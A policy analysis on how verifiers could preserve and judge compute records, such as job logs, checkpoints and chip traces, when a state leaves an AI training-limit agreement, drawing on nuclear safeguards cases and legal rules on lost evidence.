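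Copying should start with the smallest and most useful records, such as job logs, power readings and the random numbers needed to open commitments. These can be copied on the first day. No server should leave the building until the custodian has confirmed that it has the server's logs and an inspector has noted the serial numbers of its chips. Companies can lose records the same way when they wipe the computers of departing staff. The Sedona Conference cites a 2007 case in which a federal court in Colorado sanctioned the food company Land O'Lakes for wiping former key employees' hard drives when backup tapes were no longer available.

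The custodian should run the reading test on its own machines and without the operator's help, since it won't have that help after exit. It decrypts each sampled file, checks the hash and tries to find a particular fact, such as which job server 112 ran at noon on a given day. The sample should cover each type of record separately, because reading failures tend to cluster by type. For example, a lost key might make every network log unreadable but leave the power logs intact. Testing 60 random files of one type gives a 95% chance of finding a problem that affects 5% of all files of that type, so five types need 300 files. Checkpoints need a tougher test, in which the custodian loads one and re-runs a short stretch of training.

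Interviews come next because the verifier can then ask about specific failures. The most useful people are often technicians who know what the storage system deletes and who can change a log. Their accounts may differ from the official one. In July 2026, the newspapers suing OpenAI asked the court to penalize it, alleging that it had hidden and destroyed evidence. Their filing relies partly on an employee's sworn testimony, which they say contradicts the company's earlier claims (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, the newspapers say OpenAI concealed for two years that it had tools to search its data for their articles.

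A state can put much more pressure on witnesses than a company can. Scher and colleagues would let the United States and China interview researchers, but the researcher's own government may supervise the interviews to prevent misconduct. An engineer is unlikely to admit deleting logs in front of an official who ordered the deletion. The draft's whistleblower protections would help, since they include asylum for the whole family and a confidential way to report. The verifier should tell every interviewee about these protections and offer a second conversation without an official present.

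For each archive, the signed list gives the types of record, the dates they cover, their hashes and the location of each copy. For each gap, it gives the cause, the date it was discovered and any evidence. The technicians responsible should sign along with a government representative, because the representative may know nothing about the files. In February, the verifier should repeat the comparison for everything created since the first round, including the June logs. Records from the last days before exit will still be missing, so the operator should keep sending hourly roots until the final hour and deliver the remaining logs that day.

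### Innocent losses

Some gaps on the list will have innocent causes. An ordinary deletion schedule is the easiest to confirm, because it follows a written policy and removes everything past a certain age. It wouldn't explain a three-week gap in the middle of a log. A schedule is an innocent cause only for deletions made before the ban starts, and only if the agreement allowed the operator to delete those records.

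Equipment failure is almost certain over a long retention period. The full set of checkpoints from the 40-billion-parameter run would fill 28 disks of 20 terabytes each. If 1.5% of disks fail each year and the operator keeps a single copy, there is a 95% chance of losing at least one disk in seven years. A second copy, with regular checks and prompt replacement, makes permanent loss unlikely. Operators should report a failure within days and keep the broken disk, because a specialist may be able to recover the data or tell whether someone damaged the disk on purpose. Disk failures usually destroy a mixture of files, so one that removed only the logs for June 3 to 20 would be suspicious.

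Companies may also close, and the MIRI draft makes this more likely at the worst time, because a firm that rents out AI chips has no business left once the state has removed them. Its staff will look for other jobs, and a liquidator who knows nothing about the agreement may sell the servers with the disks inside. As soon as the state gives notice, each operator should name a successor for its records and give that successor the passwords and keys. The ban on deletion should also bind liquidators, and the verifier should interview staff early if a company is in financial trouble.

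### Ninety days

A state leaving the Chemical Weapons Convention has to give only 90 days' notice. It must notify all the other members and the UN Security Council, among others, and state the extraordinary events behind its decision, according to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The withdrawal article doesn't require the state to provide records. An AI agreement could require a leaving state to attach its current chip register and a list of its archives to the notice, and could start the notice period only once it has provided both.

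If the exit date in the hypothetical case stays the same, 90 days' notice would come on December 1, 2030. By then the suspected run has been over for more than five months, and the ban can't save anything the operator deleted in the meantime. The steps now have to overlap:

| Step | Twelve months | Ninety days | No notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on deletion | From March 1, 2030 | From December 1, 2030 | No clear start |
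| Final declaration | March 31, then monthly | December 15, with one update | None, only the last routine register |
| Comparison | April and May, repeated in February | December 15 to January 10, once | Only for records already deposited |
| Copying | April to June | December 1 to January 20, most important files first | Too late |
| Reading test | July | January 20 to 31 | Only on copies already abroad |
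| Interviews | August and September | First half of February, key staff only | Only with people outside the country |
| Signed list | February | February 22, with open questions | The verifier writes its own |

The operator can still easily copy the small records in time, but may not be able to copy every checkpoint. If the state has 15 archives as large as the one from the 40-billion-parameter run, copying them all over one 10-gigabit line would take 78 days, and the shorter calendar allows 51. Copying every tenth checkpoint first would take about eight days and give the verifier at least some checkpoints from each run. The operator could then copy the rest, starting with the runs closest to the limit.

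The short calendar also leaves no time for a full second comparison or for much repair. If the reading test fails on January 31, the operator has 29 days to find a lost key, compared with seven months if it fails in July, and a state that wants to hide something can easily delay for 29 days. Supervised removal of the chips would also take time from the same inspectors. The four months that Finke recommends would add about a month, which the verifier should reserve for repairs.

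### An exit without notice

A state may also stop cooperating before it gives notice, as North Korea did when it expelled nuclear inspectors shortly before announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Or it may destroy the evidence first and then follow the procedure. Suppose the government decides in January 2030 to leave, deletes three years of logs in February and gives notice on March 1. The ban would come too late to protect those logs, and even a standing duty to keep records would not bring them back.

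Lawyers face the same problem when the person holding the files is the one under investigation. The Sedona Conference notes that if that person might destroy the files on learning of the case, it may be prudent to collect them before sending a hold notice. A treaty can do the equivalent by requiring routine deposits. The verifier collects copies throughout membership, when the state has no particular reason to destroy anything, so it already has them when the state's intentions change.

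The operator could deposit job logs often because the files are small. The suspected data center has 250 servers, so at one 100-byte entry per server per hour, a week of logs comes to about 4 megabytes, smaller than many photographs. The operator could send them every Monday, encrypted so that nobody can open them unless enough key holders take part.

The interval between deposits determines how much a state can hide by leaving suddenly. The suspected run starts on Monday, June 3, and passes the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after about six days. If the state stops cooperating on June 20, the day the run ends, a custodian that receives weekly deposits already has the logs up to June 16. These include the days when the run crossed the limit, although the labels on the entries may be false. If deposits are made at the end of each month, the custodian has nothing from June.

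A missed deposit is also a warning. Under the dispute rules that Scher and colleagues propose, a state must acknowledge another member's concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the deposit due on June 24 didn't arrive and another member complained that day, the explanation would be due by June 29. If the council agreed immediately to an inspection, it could follow by July 1, just soon enough to save the June 3 records from a 30-day deletion schedule. The ban on deletion should start as soon as a deposit is overdue, even if the state insists that it is still a member in good standing.

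Deposits don't protect everything, because few governments would send checkpoints abroad every week. After a sudden exit, the verifier probably couldn't re-run any training it hadn't already tested. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger measure that they left out of their draft, putting important AI infrastructure in other countries, where the remaining members could seize it. This would also keep the records outside the departing state, but a major power would probably refuse.

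## What nuclear and arms control records have shown

No state has left an AI agreement, but nuclear inspectors have often had to judge past conduct from incomplete evidence. South Africa destroyed the technical documents of its weapons program before it admitted building bombs. North Korea handed over plant records five years after announcing that it had left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Iran is still a member of the NPT, but it has withheld recordings made by the inspectors' own cameras.

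### Records at nuclear plants

Most states without nuclear weapons have a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that follows a model text from the early 1970s, INFCIRC/153. Under paragraphs 51 to 58, a state must arrange for records in each *material balance area*, usually a plant or part of a plant where operators measure the nuclear material that enters and leaves. The accounting records list every change in the stock, the results of each physical stocktaking and all later corrections. For each batch, they give the date of the change and, where relevant, the material's origin and destination. The operating records show how the plant arrived at those figures. They cover the calibration of tanks and instruments, estimates of measurement error, the steps in each stocktaking and any investigation of an accidental loss.

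Inspectors compare these records with the reports that the state has sent to the IAEA. They also measure material themselves and check that the plant's instruments work. The result is a single figure for each area:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 800, ships 790 and measures 106 at the end. It should have 110, so 4 kilograms are unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. If the plant can measure its receipts only to within 1%, the error alone could be 8 kilograms, so the 4-kilogram shortfall would not prove that any plutonium was missing. The plant's operating records help inspectors decide how large an error is plausible.

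The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) compares nuclear material accounting to financial accounting and stock control but warns of "vast differences". For AI, chip inventories are closer to financial accounts because inspectors can count chips exactly. Compute logs are more like a plutonium plant's records, because utilization varies so much that some chip-hours will always be hard to explain.

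The state must keep its nuclear records for at least five years, though the model text doesn't say when the five years begin. The bigger problem is that paragraph 26 keeps the agreement in force only "as long as the State is party" to the NPT. If a state leaves when a record is two years old, it can argue that it no longer has to keep the record for the remaining three, and the inspectors would have to rely on the general law of treaties to dispute this. Even if they won, the state could keep the files and refuse to show them, because the inspectors' right to examine the records comes from the same agreement.

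If a state withdrew, the IAEA would still have the state's reports. States must report each month's stock changes within 30 days of the end of the month, so only the last month or two would be missing. But the calibrations and raw measurements needed to check those reports are at the plant.

### Safeguards on particular items

Some older IAEA agreements cover particular items, such as a reactor supplied by another country, rather than all of a state's nuclear material. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints INFCIRC/66, which sets out the rules for these agreements. Safeguards apply to the supplied items and any material the state produces with them, such as plutonium from a supplied reactor, whether or not the state belongs to the NPT.

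Whether these safeguards outlast the agreement depends on its wording. The rules describe continued safeguards on produced material as "desirable", but they also allow safeguards to end when an agreement expires. In 1973, the IAEA's board asked for stronger wording in new agreements, under which the duties on supplied and produced material continue until the agency releases the material. However, states have to keep the records for only two years.

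Iran has an NPT safeguards agreement and other safeguards agreements that cover only specific items. Article 23 of the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974) suspends safeguards under the other agreements while the NPT agreement is in force. If Iran left the NPT, the suspended safeguards could in principle resume, but they would probably not cover the enrichment plants Iran built for itself.

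Chip exporters could use the same approach. A supply agreement could require the buyer's government to keep usage logs for as long as the chips work, and to keep the training-run records of any model trained on them, as safeguards on a reactor extend to the plutonium it produces. The duty would continue if the buyer's country left the AI agreement, because it would come from the supply agreement. This is a fairly good backup for states that depend on imported chips, but it would not cover smuggled chips or chips a state makes itself.

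### START and New START

The United States and Russia exchanged data on their strategic weapons while their treaties were operating, rather than relying on each other to preserve archives. Under START I, in force from 1994 to 2009, each side gave the other a database of its missiles, launchers, bombers and bases, and updated it every six months. New START, which took effect in February 2011, continued the exchange and required a unique identifier for every missile and heavy bomber. Between updates, the two countries notified each other of movements, conversions and eliminations, exchanging more than 25,000 notifications in twelve years.

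Inspectors could check the database up to 18 times a year. At a missile base, they chose a missile after arriving, and the hosts had to show how many warheads it carried, using covers to hide the warheads' design. If the number in the database was wrong, the inspectors would know at once. They could also compare identifiers with those in the database.

Inspections under the New START treaty stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data, though it said it would respect the treaty's limits. The United States then withheld its own database and most of its notifications. The treaty expired in February 2026.

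Neither country could take back the data it had already sent. The United States still had Russia's figures for September 1, 2022, which listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, on 540 missiles and bombers. It also had twelve years of earlier databases and inspection reports. But when the treaty expired, the latest figures were more than three years old and the last inspection had taken place almost six years earlier. The US government could say only that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit in 2024 and might have exceeded it slightly.

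The START data exchange is a good model for chip inventories but less useful for training runs. The START databases recorded which weapons existed and where they were, and a satellite or an inspector could check much of that later. Inspecting a chip later is less helpful for checking records of training runs, because the chip looks much the same whether it trained a model or served one.

### South Africa

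South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and gave the IAEA its first inventory of nuclear material that October. The government did not mention that it had built six nuclear bombs and taken them apart. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the program in March 1993, after the government had destroyed the documents on how to design and build the weapons.

The most important surviving records were those of the pilot enrichment plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria, which had made the highly enriched uranium for the bombs. The plant began producing it in 1978, stopped for almost two years after a breakdown in 1979, and closed in February 1990. Inspectors had to work out whether South Africa had declared all the uranium it produced.

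They could check the total because enrichment doesn't create or destroy uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. What goes in must come out, either in the product or in the *tails*, the depleted uranium left over:

product = feed × (feed share − tails share) ÷ (product share − tails share)

The percentages here are shares of uranium-235. Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, at 0.711%, and makes a product of 90%. If the tails contain 0.45%, the plant has made about 292 kilograms of product. If they contain 0.40%, it has made about 347 kilograms. An error of 0.05 percentage points in the tails figure therefore changes the estimate by 55 kilograms, roughly the amount in one South African bomb.

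The IAEA's first calculation for the real plant showed an apparent discrepancy. Inspectors then reviewed the daily operating records, which showed how the plant had run and when it had been idle, and concluded that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced. They also audited records of the uranium that the weapons makers had received and returned.

Physical evidence supported the paperwork. Inspectors measured the uranium in storage, examined what remained of the weapons equipment and watched workers fill the two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert with concrete. South Africa also let them visit any relevant place on request, within reason, and made former staff available for questions.

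Inspectors could not use South Africa's records to rule out a small amount of missing nuclear material, because the measurement errors were too large. The uranium accounts also could not replace the destroyed documents as evidence of what the country had learned about weapon design or whether it had shared that knowledge. The inspectors reached a favorable conclusion despite incomplete records partly because the government wanted them to succeed. A state that leaves an AI agreement after a secret training run would probably give inspectors much less help.

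The case also suggests that five years is too short a retention period. When inspectors arrived in late 1991, the oldest records of highly enriched uranium were almost 14 years old. Under a five-year rule counted from each record's creation, South Africa could have thrown away every record from before late 1986, a period that covers more than half of the plant's productive life.

### North Korea

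North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but accepted safeguards only in April 1992. In its first declaration, it said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and analyzed the traces they found.

Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the operation took place:

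americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = e^(0.0485 × years) − 1

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is 5% one year after the plutonium is separated, 10% after two years and 16% after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, all the samples should have given the same date. Instead, they indicated at least three operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also didn't match the waste that was supposed to come from the same fuel.

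The samples were good evidence that the declaration was false, but they couldn't show how much plutonium the other operations had produced. Inspectors might have been able to work that out from the waste, and American satellite images showed two sites that seemed to hold it. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to the sites. North Korea refused, gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT in March, and suspended the notice in June, a day before it would have taken effect.

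The fuel in the reactor was another source of evidence. Inspectors wanted to set aside selected rods, because a rod's composition and position in the core would show how long it had been there and therefore whether the operators had replaced the fuel before. In May and June 1994, North Korea unloaded about 8,000 rods too quickly for inspectors to do this, and without keeping track of the rods' positions. It still had all the rods, but they were nearly useless as a record of the reactor's past. An AI developer could do something similar by keeping every checkpoint file but losing the order in which it saved them.

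North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced its final withdrawal in January 2003. In May 2008, five years after withdrawing, it gave an American diplomat about 18,000 pages of operating records for the reactor and the reprocessing plant, dating back to 1986, during negotiations over its nuclear program. No inspector could have compelled North Korea to keep these records, but the operators needed them to run the plant, and the government could use them in the talks. AI developers have a similar reason to keep code and final weights that they still use, but much less reason to keep a three-year-old job log.

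The records described the reactor's daily operation, so outside experts could use them to estimate how much plutonium it had made. But North Korea had written them, and it had lied in 1992. Officials told reporters that the paper itself carried traces of highly enriched uranium, although the records concerned plutonium and North Korea denied having an enrichment program. The traces were not conclusive, since they could have come from contaminated equipment or another building. North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant in 2010.

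The reactor's graphite could have tested the records. Its fuel sits in blocks of graphite, which contain tiny amounts of boron as an impurity. In nature, there is about one atom of boron-10 for every four of boron-11. A running reactor floods the graphite with neutrons, which destroy boron-10 far more readily, so the ratio falls:

ratio now = original ratio × e^(−σΦ)

Here Φ is the total number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimeter, and σ, about 3.8 × 10⁻²¹ square centimeters, measures how readily boron-10 absorbs them. If Φ is 2 × 10²⁰, the ratio falls from 0.25 to about 0.12. With samples from different parts of the core and a computer model of the reactor, physicists can use Φ to estimate all the plutonium the reactor has ever made. After long exposure, almost no boron-10 is left, so they use other impurities such as titanium. In a test on a British power reactor,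 the estimate came within a few percent of the known figure.

The operators can't reverse this change in the graphite and could get rid of it only by rebuilding the core. But North Korea refused to let anyone take samples, so inspectors couldn't use this evidence to settle anything. In November 2008 it said that it would allow only site visits, document checks and interviews with technicians, and the talks broke down the next month. The reactor has run again since, which adds to the neutron count and makes the earlier production harder to isolate.

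### Iran

Iran decided in February 2021 to stop applying the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA (2021) described a compromise it reached with Iran on February 21. Monitoring would continue for up to three months, and the two sides later extended the arrangement to June 24. The cameras would keep recording, but the IAEA could see the recordings only if Iran returned to the deal. Until then, the data would stay in Iran under seal.

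Four days after the deadline passed without a settlement, an Iranian spokesman said there had been no new decision on whether to delete the footage, according to The Iran Primer. Iran kept the cameras running, and it had promised to hand over the recordings if the parties restored the deal, as the Arms Control Association notes. The arrangement preserved the evidence for a time, but it also let Iran bargain with the recordings.

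Some of the evidence was already gone. In June 2021, an incident damaged IAEA equipment at a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts. When inspectors saw the four cameras in September, one was in pieces and another was severely damaged. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing, according to an IAEA report that Bloomberg (2021) obtained. The IAEA did not install replacement cameras until December, and the workshop may have made parts in the meantime.

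In June 2022, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to remove the monitoring equipment. Inspectors took down 27 cameras and two monitoring devices and stored them on site under IAEA seals. The IAEA said it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if monitoring resumed within three to four weeks. After that, it warned, it would lose *continuity of knowledge*, the unbroken record that assures inspectors that nothing has changed unnoticed since their last check.

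By September, the gap had lasted more than twelve weeks. The IAEA said that Iran would have to provide all its records for that period, and that inspectors would have to confirm that the older recordings were complete and accurate. Even then, "considerable challenges would remain" in matching Iran's centrifuges and heavy water to the earlier inventory. Three years later, the IAEA (2025) concluded that it could never restore its continuity of knowledge about centrifuge production.

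An AI verifier could tolerate even less of a gap, because the suspected training run in the hypothetical case lasts seventeen and a half days. A state could complete it within the gap of three to four weeks that the IAEA thought it could manage. Sealed logs kept in the departing state would also share the weakness of Iran's recordings, because the state could decide when, or whether, anyone opened them.

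The records of Iran's uranium were better. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts the stockpile on June 13, 2025, at 9,874.9 kilograms, including 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60%, close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of the 60% material, so the figure for the other 8 kilograms must come from Iran's own information and estimates based on past operating records. Physical samples from April 2021 had also confirmed Iran's statement that its enrichment levels had fluctuated, showing a level of up to 63%.

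These figures show what Iran probably had on the day the Israeli bombing began, but not what happened to it afterwards. In June 2026, the IAEA (2026) announced that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the declared material at the bombed sites, including the 440 kilograms. Satellite images had shown regular traffic around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its most enriched uranium, but they couldn't show whether the vehicles carried anything away.

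Iran declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that morning. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A late entry in a chip register would be just as hard to use if the state left before anyone had visited the site.

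Iran blames the attacks on its nuclear sites for the interruption of inspections. It told the IAEA in November 2026 that talks on inspections can't proceed while the American president threatens further strikes, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). But the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) says that no technical reason prevents inspectors from returning. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but have not seen any of the sites bombed in June 2025. On November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

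Iran has a motive to use the strikes as an excuse, but the strikes probably did destroy evidence. The IAEA had left its cameras and recordings in storage at several sites, including Natanz and Isfahan, and the attackers bombed both. It is unclear whether those recordings survive. If members of an AI agreement bombed a data center they suspected of hosting a secret training run, they could likewise destroy the logs that would show whether the run took place.

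Iran may also leave the NPT. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that its parliament discussed this in November. Ten days later, a senior member of parliament said that several withdrawal bills were ready and awaited a decision from the country's leaders, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026). If Iran left, Article 26 would end the safeguards agreement, and Iran could argue that its duty to keep the plant records had ended too.

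### Does AI have anything like reactor graphite?

Training a model leaves some physical traces, but none is as informative as reactor graphite. A running reactor produces both neutrons and plutonium, so neutron damage to the graphite is a reliable guide to plutonium production. Signs of use on a chip are a poorer guide to training, because a chip can run for years without training anything.

| Trace | What it might show | Why it is weaker than graphite |
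|---|---|---|
| Aging of a chip's transistors | Roughly how long the chip worked under load | Heat and voltage affect aging, and serving a model causes it too |
| Write counters in storage drives | How much data the drive has ever saved | The operator can replace the drive or save checkpoints elsewhere |
| Weights of a finished model | Roughly how much computing it needed, and the latest events in its training data | The state can delete or hide the weights |
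| Wear on power and cooling equipment | Whether the building ran at high load | It doesn't show which jobs caused the load |

The write counters may be the most useful of these. Many drives keep a running total of the data written to them, which owners use to judge when a drive will wear out. The 1,000 checkpoints of the 40-billion-parameter model take up 560 terabytes, and a center that only serves finished models has little reason to save that much. A large total would be suspicious, though backups or customers' files could also explain it. The drive's own software keeps the count, so a skilled state could probably alter it.

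A model's weights can show the earliest date it could have been trained, but the verifier needs to know the latest. If a model knows about events from May 2030, some of its training must have taken place after them. In the hypothetical case, that would not prove a violation, because the state could have collected the data in May 2030 and trained the model after its exit in March 2031. Estimates of the computing used to train a model are also uncertain, since a developer can use much less computing by training it on a stronger model's answers.

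Chipmakers could design a better trace. Chips already contain fuses that the maker burns once to store permanent settings. A future chip could burn one for every 10²⁰ operations. At the speed assumed for the suspected run, about 10¹⁵ operations a second, an H100 built this way would burn one fuse roughly every 28 hours, or about 1,600 in five years of continuous work. The suspected run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, spread over 2,000 chips for seventeen and a half days, would require 1.5 × 10²¹ operations per chip and burn 15 fuses in each.

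Nobody could restore a burned fuse, so wiping the servers would not erase the count. If a data center's operator claimed that its chips had stood idle, a rise of 15 on every chip would disprove it. If the operator claimed instead that the chips had served customers, the verifier could not disprove that from the count alone and would need power readings, network traffic or invoices. The circuit that controls when fuses burn would also have to resist tampering by the chip's owner, which is the same unsolved problem as secure metering. Chips already in data centers would not have the feature.

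These traces are weak but worth collecting before a state exits. When inspectors supervise the removal of a state's chips, they can also copy the write counters from its storage drives and keep a random sample of chips for later tests. The graphite at Yongbyon is still in North Korea, out of inspectors' reach, so an AI verifier would do better to take its samples out of the country during the notice period.

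## What to conclude when records are missing or altered

Suppose that in 2032, after the engineer's allegation, the verifier asks for the job logs of June 3 to 20, 2030, and the departing state doesn't produce them. The state may have deleted them to hide a secret run, lost them in a fire, or kept them but refused to show them to a rival. An *adverse inference* is a conclusion drawn against a party because it failed to produce evidence under its control. How strong that inference should be depends on what happened to the logs, which the verifier doesn't know at first.

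### Altered, destroyed, withheld or lost

| Finding | Evidence for it | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Records altered | The log doesn't match the root the state sent at the time, and the mismatches fall in the hours under suspicion | A change of file format or a damaged disk |
| Records destroyed | The verifier opened entries from the archive before exit, and the state can no longer produce it | A deletion schedule that nobody switched off |
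| Access refused | The state says it has the file, and a neutral inspector confirms that the hash matches | The state has already deleted the file and is bluffing |
| Records lost by accident | The operator reported the loss at once and kept the broken equipment, and unrelated files disappeared too | A staged accident |

Outsiders can't tell whether a state is withholding records or has destroyed them, but a simple test can distinguish the two. A neutral inspector hashes the file inside the departing state and reports only whether it matches the root hash recorded earlier, so the state can't easily cite secrecy as a reason to refuse. A staged accident is harder to expose, but it helps if the agreement required two copies in different cities, because one fire then can't explain the loss of both.

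An altered log can be the most informative of these findings if a custodian abroad has the original, because comparing the two shows what the state wanted to hide. The verifier should look for the original before drawing conclusions. American judges expect the same. In *Hubbard v. Crow*, described on the legal site Mondaq, the plaintiffs had asked for a podcast recording to be edited and did not produce the original. The judge refused to penalize them because the other side hadn't shown that the original could not be recovered.

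### The Corfu Channel judgment

On October 22, 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters near Corfu, and 44 people died. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice had to decide whether Albania knew about the mines, although Britain had no direct proof. The court held that a state's control of its territory doesn't by itself make the state responsible or shift the burden of proof. But that control often prevents the victim from obtaining direct evidence, so the victim may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. The resulting inferences must leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

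The evidence met that standard because several facts supported each other. Albania watched the strait closely enough to fire on passing ships. Laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, and the minelayers would have passed within about 500 meters of the shore. When experts sent an unlit boat past an Albanian lookout post on a moonless night, observers at the post could see and hear it. Albania had also complained loudly about British ships in its waters without protesting about the mines. The judges held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five.

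The judges rejected the more serious charge that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. A former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two ships a few days before the explosions, but they wanted more certainty for such a serious accusation. The engineer in the hypothetical case is in much the same position. A first-hand account is a good reason to ask for the logs, but it probably wouldn't prove the violation without them.

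Not all the judges accepted the inference about Albania's knowledge. Krylov, in *Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov (translation)*, doubted that indirect evidence could make one state responsible to another. Judge Zoričić argued that Albania's odd behavior proved little because its government was new and had no experience of international practice. Zoričić's objection applies to AI records too, because a government in turmoil after leaving an agreement may lose files and answer letters badly without having anything to hide.

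Britain also withheld evidence, citing naval secrecy when the International Court of Justice asked for the ships' orders. The judges drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the ships' conduct supported. They had other evidence of that conduct, but a verifier investigating a secret training run may have very little. An AI agreement should therefore specify in advance what a state may withhold on grounds of secrecy.

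Three weeks after the explosions, Britain swept the strait against Albania's wishes, partly to secure the mines before anyone could remove them. The judges relied on what the sweep found but ruled unanimously that it violated Albania's sovereignty. They feared that only powerful states would be able to use a right to seize evidence abroad. By that reasoning, the remaining members of an AI agreement could not lawfully raid a data center in the state that left to get its logs.

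### When the state doesn't appear

In *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights required proof beyond reasonable doubt even though Russia had stopped taking part. The court drew inferences from the limited access given to independent monitors, and it found that Russia's failure to cooperate was itself a breach. An AI panel should likewise make separate findings on whether a state failed to produce logs and whether it carried out a secret training run, since the second finding needs more evidence.

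The judges could rule only on what Russia did before its exit date, but they could consider later events when assessing that conduct. If a state wiped its servers a month after leaving an AI agreement, a panel with the same power could treat that as evidence about a training run from before the exit, even if it had no authority to punish the wiping.

The European Court of Human Rights also used reports by United Nations investigators, who needed only reasonable grounds for their conclusions. The court gave their factual findings significant weight but applied its own, higher standard of proof. An AI agreement could similarly let the verifier have an archive opened on reasonable grounds, but require much stronger proof for a finding that the state broke the training limit.

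### Rule 37(e)

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic records in American federal courts. It applies only if a party should have kept the information for a lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to keep it, and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to repair the harm. The judge may presume that the lost information was unfavorable to the party that lost it, or decide the case against that party, only if it intended to deprive its opponent of the information.

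The official commentary, reprinted in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)*, explains why carelessness isn't enough to presume that a lost file was damaging. Someone who destroys a file to keep it out of court probably expected it to hurt their case. A file lost through negligence could have helped either side, so presuming the worst might skew the case in a way the file itself wouldn't have. Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether carelessness was enough before the rule took effect in December 2015, according to the Judicature article *Rule 37(e)* (2015). The older case law still governs physical evidence, so some American courts could treat the destruction of a chip more harshly than the deletion of a log. An AI agreement should use the same test for both.

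Judges usually have to infer intent from the circumstances. *Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017) describes a case in which a judge found intent after a man with long IT experience deleted large amounts of data and had no credible explanation. In another case, a company had followed its routine deletion policy in good faith, and the judge did not find intent. When an executive of the headset maker Plantronics deleted many emails in bad faith, the judge made the company prove that the missing emails were irrelevant and ordered it to pay $3 million.

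Judges also have milder options. One judge barred a party from testifying about what he had seen in a missing section of video. An AI panel could similarly refuse to consider a state's own summary of a log that the state had failed to keep.

The party asking for an adverse inference has to prove intent, and some trial judges required "clear and convincing" evidence of it. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, held that intent need only be more likely than not. Richard Hoffer had sued police officers for using a taser on him, and one of the two videos was missing. An officer testified that it had "somehow been overwritten". Hoffer still lost, partly because the trial judge saw no clear evidence that the video had ever existed. A verifier that opened random entries from an archive before the state left the agreement can avoid this difficulty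 by showing that the archive was real.

| Tribunal | What it may conclude | What it needs | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | A state knew of an unlawful act on its territory | Several linked facts, beyond mere control of the territory | No room for reasonable doubt |
| European Court of Human Rights | A state violated the Convention | Evidence from any source, with inferences from restricted access | Beyond reasonable doubt |
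| US federal court, lesser measures | The loss harmed the other side | Failure to take reasonable steps | The judge decides who must show harm |
| US federal court, severest measures | The lost records were unfavorable | Intent to deprive the other side of them | More likely than not |

### How much missing records prove

Simple arithmetic shows why courts want more than a missing file. Suppose that 100 states leave the agreement and that 10 of them secretly violated it, so the prior chance of a violation is 10%. Records are missing in 80% of the violators and, through accidents, in 10% of the compliant states. That makes 8 violators and 9 compliant states with missing records. If the verifier knows only that a state's records are missing, the chance that the state violated the agreement is

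8 ÷ (8 + 9) = 47%.

Missing records have raised the chance of a violation from 10% to almost half, so a violation is still slightly less likely than not.

Now suppose that half of the compliant states withhold their records to protect military or commercial secrets. There are still 8 violators without records, but 45 compliant states now lack them too, so the chance that a state with missing records is a violator falls to 8 ÷ 53, or 15%. Any arrangement that lets an honest state show its logs safely, such as a sealed room or a neutral committee, therefore makes missing records stronger evidence of a violation. If it brings the share of compliant states without records back down from 50% to 10%, the chance rises from 15% to 47%. Confidentiality thus helps the inspectors as well as the state being inspected, although governments tend to see it as a concession to that state.

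Better storage helps for the same reason. If second copies cut the share of compliant states with missing records to 2%, the chance that a state with missing records violated the agreement rises to 82%.

| Chance of violation before the records go missing | 2% of compliant states lack records | 10% lack them | 50% lack them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29% | 7% | 2% |
| 10% | 82% | 47% | 15% |
| 30% | 94% | 77% | 41% |

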